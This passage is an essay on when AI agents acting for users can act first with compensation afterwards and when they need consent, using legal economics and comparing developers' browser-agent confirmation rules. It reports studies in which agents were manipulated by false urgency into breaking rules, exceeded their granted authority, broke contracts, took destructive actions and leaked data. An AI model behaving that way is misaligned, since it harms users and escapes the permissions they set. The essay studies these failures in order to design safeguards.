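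| Rule | When the agent queries the shop | Average net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|
| The shop must consent, and bargaining fails | Never | $0 |
| The provider may query without paying | Always | −$20 |
| The provider must pay $100 in damages | When the benefit is $130 | $15 |
| Somebody knows both figures and decides | When the benefit is $130 and the harm is $60 | $17.50 |

Damages achieve most of what a court with perfect knowledge could, because the provider knows its own benefit and can decide whether it is worth paying $100, without the court having to learn that benefit. Nozick's complaint about fairness remains, since the provider keeps any gain and a shop that suffers $140 of harm receives only $100.

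The argument doesn't carry over well to a user's own money and files. The user knows what a purchase would be worth to them and what they would give up by spending the money, while the agent has to guess, so letting the agent act first wastes the user's better information. Kaplow and Shavell themselves tried to explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules. One difficulty with damages for possessions is that if courts valued every laptop at the average price, people would take the ones worth more than average. Another is that the owner could take the laptop back on the same terms.

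### If asking costs almost nothing

Kaplow and Shavell's case for damages, like Calabresi and Melamed's, is strongest when bargaining fails. AI agents may remove one common reason it fails, which is the cost of making a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and this cost is low enough, the people involved can reach the best arrangement themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites economists who think agents could bring about a "Coasean Singularity", in which deals become much cheaper to make.

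In the tennis court case, the user's agent could offer the neighbour's agent $20 for the slot. If the neighbour had already told their agent to accept anything above $10, the reply would take milliseconds. A person would need nearly 17 hours to contact 500 shops at two minutes each, but agents don't tire and can run thousands of negotiations at once, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out. If asking comes to cost less than handling a claim, even the efficient rule that Nozick considered would require an agent to ask first.

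However, sending the question is easier than answering it. The neighbour's agent can answer at once only if the neighbour has already decided what a Saturday game is worth. Otherwise it must interrupt the neighbour or guess, and guessing has the same weakness as automated checkers that predict consent instead of obtaining it. An agent could learn prices for things its owner trades often, but people rarely know in advance what they would charge for a private letter.

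Fast negotiation can also fail for trivial reasons. *Agentic Copyright* describes one agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and another that walks away after two, so they never agree. If a dozen agents request the same work at once, the seller's agent may take this as high demand and raise its price until they all leave. Designers can fix problems like these with shared rules for negotiation.

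Hold-outs are harder to fix because they result from what each side stands to gain. Suppose the court is worth $15 to the neighbour, who thinks it is equally likely to be worth $25 or $60 to the user. Asking $25 guarantees a gain of $10. Asking $60 succeeds half the time but gains $22.50 on average, so a shrewd agent asks $60. If the court is worth $25 to the user, the deal fails, although both could have gained. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that more capable AI may not solve such problems by default, since they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

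Larger groups also face incentives that easier negotiation doesn't remove. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation harms one another through the market for their products. All the firms would do better if they limited automation, but each would gain by exceeding the limit, so an agreement wouldn't hold even if negotiating it cost nothing. Likewise, agents acting for Calabresi and Melamed's 1,000 landowners could exchange offers in seconds, but each owner would still have a reason to demand more than $10,000.

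An agent that negotiates can also be manipulated. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, when the instructions only reported the regulation and mentioned the small fine, an employee's claim that a deadline was urgent cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored only one of the twelve models to 100%. The employee was on the agent's own side, but a rival's agent could also invent a deadline to persuade an agent to give up its owner's court.

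Some deals are bad even without manipulation. When the models in Sajja and Zimmermann's study negotiated, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but 15.1% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. In one of the settings with the most uncertainty over prices and deliveries, only three of nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. An agent's quick agreement is therefore weak evidence that its owner gained. Because the models often broke their contracts, it is also weak evidence that the other side will keep its side of the deal.

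Bargaining doesn't help with a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. The agent that chose a women's 9 had no sign that anything was wrong, so it had nothing to negotiate about. Two agents could agree beforehand on who pays for such errors, but that would be a liability rule with a negotiated price.

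## Which actions can be paid for afterwards and which need consent first

Before anyone knows which actions will go wrong, a provider has to decide which ones its agent may take without asking. The Recourse bond system sorts actions into reversible, compensable and excluded, but only to determine what its bond covers. A provider without a bond needs a more general test that also accounts for people who never learn of a loss and people who would have refused at any price.

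### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules beforehand. The choice depends on who knows the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. An approval gate also applies beforehand, so the same four considerations apply to it, with some changes because the user decides each case instead of a public authority.

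Liability works well when the party creating a risk understands it better than an authority would, because that party can weigh the cost of precautions against the damages it expects to pay. With agents, the provider knows how often its software misreads a checkout page, while the user knows whether a colleague still needs the files in a folder. This favours holding the provider liable for technical errors and having the agent ask first when it might be wrong about what the user wants.

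Liability works badly when the responsible party can't pay for all the harm, as with the small provider that had $30,000 and risked a $100,000 loss. It also works badly when few victims claim compensation, as with the unrequested extras that only one customer in five complained about.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than an approval gate, because people make claims only when something has gone wrong, while the gate takes effort every time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and 2% of them are wrong. If each approval costs $1 and each claim costs $25 to handle, approving every purchase costs $1,000, while handling the 20 claims costs $500.

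A provider can ask permission first and still pay for harm afterwards. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither regulation nor liability works properly alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and some parties escape suit or can't pay, so using both is generally better. For agents, this is a reason to keep the provider liable even after the user approves an action, at least for errors that the permission prompt didn't show.

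### Six questions

Shavell's four considerations leave out whether someone can undo the harm, whether the victim would accept money for it, and whether there is time to ask. With those added, a designer can put six questions to each kind of action:

1. Can someone undo it?
2. Can evidence show how large the remaining loss is?
3. Will the person harmed notice, and be able to claim?
4. Can the payer cover the largest possible loss?
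5. Would full payment leave the person with nothing to object to?
6. Is there time to ask?

Undoing an action removes the loss, while payment only moves it to the provider. If an agent buys $94 shoes from a shop that takes no returns, the purchase can't be undone, but it meets the other conditions for paying afterwards: the user will see the shoes, the receipt shows how much was lost, the provider can afford the refund, and few people would mind anything except the money. The provider can therefore refund the user afterwards, and the agent doesn't need consent merely because the purchase can't be undone.

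To decide how much to pay afterwards, someone has to estimate the loss. Suppose an agent takes a new online shop offline on its opening day and fully restores it that evening. The owner notices and the provider can afford to pay, but there are no earlier sales from which to estimate what the shop lost. Cooter's argument for sanctions over prices applies here because it is easier to say that the agent should have asked than to value the harm.

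Users don't get refunds for losses that nobody notices, however generous the refund policy is. If an agent adds a $4 monthly subscription that the seller will refund at any time, the only problem is that the user may never read the card statement. The provider can fix this by sending a clear notice of each new charge. OpenAI tells developers to check the outcome of an agent's work and not rely only on the model's final answer. In Fowler's case, that answer gave the wrong total for the eggs.

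Victims may also struggle to claim compensation when they don't know that an agent was involved, or which of several companies caused the error. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the think tank Interface, describes both problems and points to British law on self-driving cars as a model. Under that law, an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the company responsible, so the victim doesn't have to work out who was at fault.

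The payer needs enough money to cover the largest possible loss, not just the usual one. Suppose a start-up's agent rents 500 cloud servers overnight for a customer's job that needed five. The agent can shut them down in seconds, the bill shows the exact cost, and the customer will certainly notice. But if the bill is $80,000 and the start-up has $30,000, the customer bears at least $50,000.

The question about full payment covers losses that money doesn't repair. An agent might tick a checkout box that sends $5 anonymously to a political campaign the user opposes. The campaign returns the money on request, so the user loses no money but can still object that the decision wasn't the agent's to make. Nozick's point about fear also applies, since people may dread some harms even if they expect full compensation.

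Lack of time to ask the user is the only failure that counts in favour of acting without asking first. Pausing the suspicious 3 a.m. transfer fails only the question about time, because the user can release the transfer later and any late fee would be small, easy to prove and easy to refund.

An agent may act first if there is evidence to measure any loss, the affected person will notice in time, funds are available to pay for the loss, and the person would not mind having had no say. If the action can be completely undone, there is no loss to measure or pay for, so only the conditions about notice and objections apply. If any applicable condition is not met, the agent should ask first. If it can't ask in time, it should do nothing or take a smaller step that meets the conditions, unless the emergency is serious enough to count as necessity.

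The agent should ask whoever would bear the harm, who may not be the user. An action that passes the test may still be worth asking about, because passing means only that payment would be an acceptable remedy. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the earlier calculation.

### Ten actions

The table assumes that the user has set a general goal without approving the specific action, and that there is time to ask. It also assumes that the provider has promised to pay up to $1,000 for any one mistake and has the money to do so, which is more than most providers offer today.

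| Action | Can someone undo it? | Evidence of the loss? | Notice and claim? | Payer good for it? | Nothing else to object to? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 of groceries, under a cap | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay afterwards |
| $400 non-refundable flight | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can pay afterwards, but worth asking |
| $500 cryptocurrency transfer | No | Only of the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask |
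| Email in the user's name | No | Rarely | Not always | Unclear | No | Ask |
| Publishing private data | No | Rarely | Often not | Unclear | No | Ask the person it concerns |
| Deleting files with a tested backup | Yes | Yes | Yes, if before the backup expires | Yes | Usually | Restore afterwards |
| Deleting files without a backup | No | Rarely | Perhaps too late | Unclear | No | Ask, or make a backup first |
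| Signing a 12-month lease at $2,000 a month | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | No | Ask |
| $5,000 share purchase | Only at a new price | Yes, if valued promptly | Yes | Up to a 20% fall | Usually | Ask, unless strict limits apply |
| Cancelling a specialist's appointment | Rarely | No | Perhaps too late | Unclear | No | Ask |

### The hard cases

The flight passes the test because the fare is on the receipt. If the agent books the wrong date and the user notices before travelling, $400 largely covers the loss. Asking first is still worthwhile, because the prompt costs $1 and, with a 2% chance of error, an attentive reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes prevents $7.20 of harm on average. The same reviewer would prevent only 90 cents of harm on the $50 grocery order, so the agent might as well place that order without asking.

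Compensating users for mistaken cryptocurrency transfers is open to fraud. The blockchain records the exact amount sent but not who owns the receiving wallet, and anyone can open a wallet without giving a name. A dishonest user could give the agent a vague instruction, let it send $500 to a wallet the user controls, and then claim a refund for the "mistake". A provider that paid such claims automatically would soon attract more of them. Requiring the user to approve the exact address and amount beforehand removes the ambiguity that this fraud relies on.

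Shares have a public price, but the user can exploit hindsight. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $50 without authority, and a week later the price is equally likely to be $45 or $55. A user who can wait that long before complaining will claim $500 if the price falls and keep the $500 gain if it rises. The user gains $250 on average, all at the provider's expense. The provider could require a decision within an hour of notifying the user and value the shares at that moment. It would also have to forbid trades such as short sales, where the trader profits if the price falls but can lose an unlimited amount if it rises.

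Cancelling the specialist's appointment may incur no fee, so under a refund policy it would count as harmless. Suppose the agent cancels because the appointment clashes with a meeting, another patient takes the slot within minutes, and the next opening is four months away. Nobody can say whether the delay harmed the user's health, or how much. The agent could avoid most of the risk by booking a new appointment before cancelling the old one, if the clinic allows it.

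The lease needs consent first, partly because a year's rent is $24,000, far more than the provider promised to pay. Even if the provider could pay that much, the user would still have to live in the flat or find someone who would. If the landlord had turned other tenants away, letting the user withdraw would also harm someone who did nothing wrong.

### What developers require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for agents that operate a web browser. OpenAI's guide is for companies that build agents on its models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describe their own products.

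| Action | OpenAI's guide | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, flights, cryptocurrency transfers and trades | Confirm each time | Not allowed | The user completes the payment |
| Email in the user's name | Confirm each time | Depends on the mode | Confirm |
| Sharing private data | Confirm, unless the user has already approved that specific use | Explicit permission | Confirm before sending a message or submitting a form |
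| Deleting files | Confirm each time | Permanent deletion not allowed | Confirm |
| Signing a lease | Confirm each time | Depends on the mode | Confirm before submitting a form; the user accepts any terms of service |
| Cancelling a medical appointment | Confirm each time | Depends on the mode | Confirm |

OpenAI's guide doesn't mention leases, but it requires confirmation whenever an agent represents the user to someone else. Google promises less than the table suggests. It says only that Gemini "aims to ask" for these confirmations and "may ask" the user to take over a payment.

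All three companies are stricter about groceries than the test requires, probably mainly because none of their rules comes with a promise to pay. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. On those terms even a $5 order fails the question about the payer, so the companies are right to involve the user. A provider that guaranteed refunds could let the agent buy groceries without asking.

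Anthropic is stricter about money than about messages, the reverse of the test's result. Claude may not make even small purchases in Chrome, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, it asks before opening a financial website. But under "Automatically approve", the default mode in one version of the product, sending an email doesn't always need explicit permission. Claude reviews each action for safety and asks when it thinks it should. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or to approve each action manually, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you".

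This may be a compromise, since people send emails much more often than they buy things, and asking them about every email would encourage them to approve without reading. A better compromise might be to let the agent send routine replies, such as confirming a meeting the user has already accepted, and have it ask about messages that make a promise or disclose something new.

OpenAI's guide requires confirmation before deleting any local or cloud data, even if a backup exists. This produces some unnecessary prompts, but software can recognise a delete command more reliably than an agent can judge whether a backup works. Replit's agent, for example, misjudged whether a backup would work. A provider could safely drop the prompt if ordinary software, rather than the model, confirmed that a recent test restore had succeeded.

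OpenAI also requires confirmation before an agent subscribes the user to notifications or unsubscribes them, even though the user can reverse either change in a few seconds. If an agent turns off bank alerts, the user may not notice its next mistake, because the message that might have revealed it will never arrive.

For a few actions, such as the final step of changing a password, OpenAI requires the user to take over rather than just approve. Approval is a weak safeguard here because a password change could give away control of the account, which the user needs in order to refuse later actions.

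These categories change over time. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as bank transfers, and reported in July 2025 that it did so in 89% of tests. OpenAI's current guide for developers lists financial transactions among the actions that need confirmation, with no separate ban on transfers.

A written policy also prevents some harms better than others. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, adding a confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero and its rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Leaks are among the hardest harms to undo or price, so a provider shouldn't rely on an instruction to the model to prevent them. Software outside the model should hold back the data until the right person agrees.

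### How context changes the answer

The name of an action is only a rough guide to its risk. A ticket sold as non-refundable may still be refundable for a day, because American rules generally require airlines to offer either free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours on tickets booked directly with them at least a week before departure. An agent that books such a ticket and notifies the user at once has taken a reversible step, but the same booking made two days before departure would not be reversible.

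Whether paying afterwards is enough also depends on the user's circumstances. A $400 mistake is a nuisance to someone with $20,000 in the bank, but for someone with $450 and rent due tomorrow, a refund in six weeks comes too late. That person's loss also includes the overdraft fee and perhaps trouble with the landlord. A provider that can't see the user's balance could ask the user for a spending limit, based on how much they could do without until a refund arrived.

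Designers can also change an action's class. If software holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, the user can cancel them, but only if they check during that time. Copying a folder before deleting it makes the deletion reversible, though the copy takes up some storage. Changing the action in this way often takes less effort than asking the user about it hundreds of times.

Permission can change while an agent is working. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, by altering the situation partway through 49 tasks. The dots responded properly in 45, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. In the other four, it was somewhat ambiguous what the dots were still allowed to do. An explicit change is easier to recognize than one the agent has to infer from context.

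### Small acts that add up

An agent's actions can each pass the test even when their combined loss fails it. The forty mistaken $50 orders in the earlier example would cost $2,000, twice what the provider in the table promised to pay for one mistake. A cap on cumulative spending would prevent this. The provider also has to add up losses across its users, since one faulty update can produce more small claims than its reserve can cover.

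Other harms accumulate in ways that a running total of dollars doesn't capture. Suppose an agent books a taxi to a clinic every Tuesday. The taxi company learns almost nothing from one trip, but after ten it could infer that the passenger is having a course of treatment. No single booking causes a measurable loss, and a spending cap wouldn't stop them. Similarly, postponing a routine scan by three months may do no harm, but an agent that does so four times has delayed it by a year.

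OpenAI saw a related pattern when it gave dots a series of tasks and changed what they were allowed to do along the way, often without telling them. The dots exceeded their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches. It judged that a reasonable user might not strongly object to the violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but an agent that runs for months has many chances to repeat them.

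A designer can apply the six questions to everything the agent has done since the user last reviewed its work, as well as to the next action. The software would keep separate totals for money spent, people who have received personal information, and deleted data whose backups will soon expire. When a total no longer passes, the agent asks for consent, even if the next step is trivial. For actions that carry a small chance of ruin, the total should be the combined risk, and it shouldn't return to zero after a review, because reviewing past actions doesn't make the next one safer.
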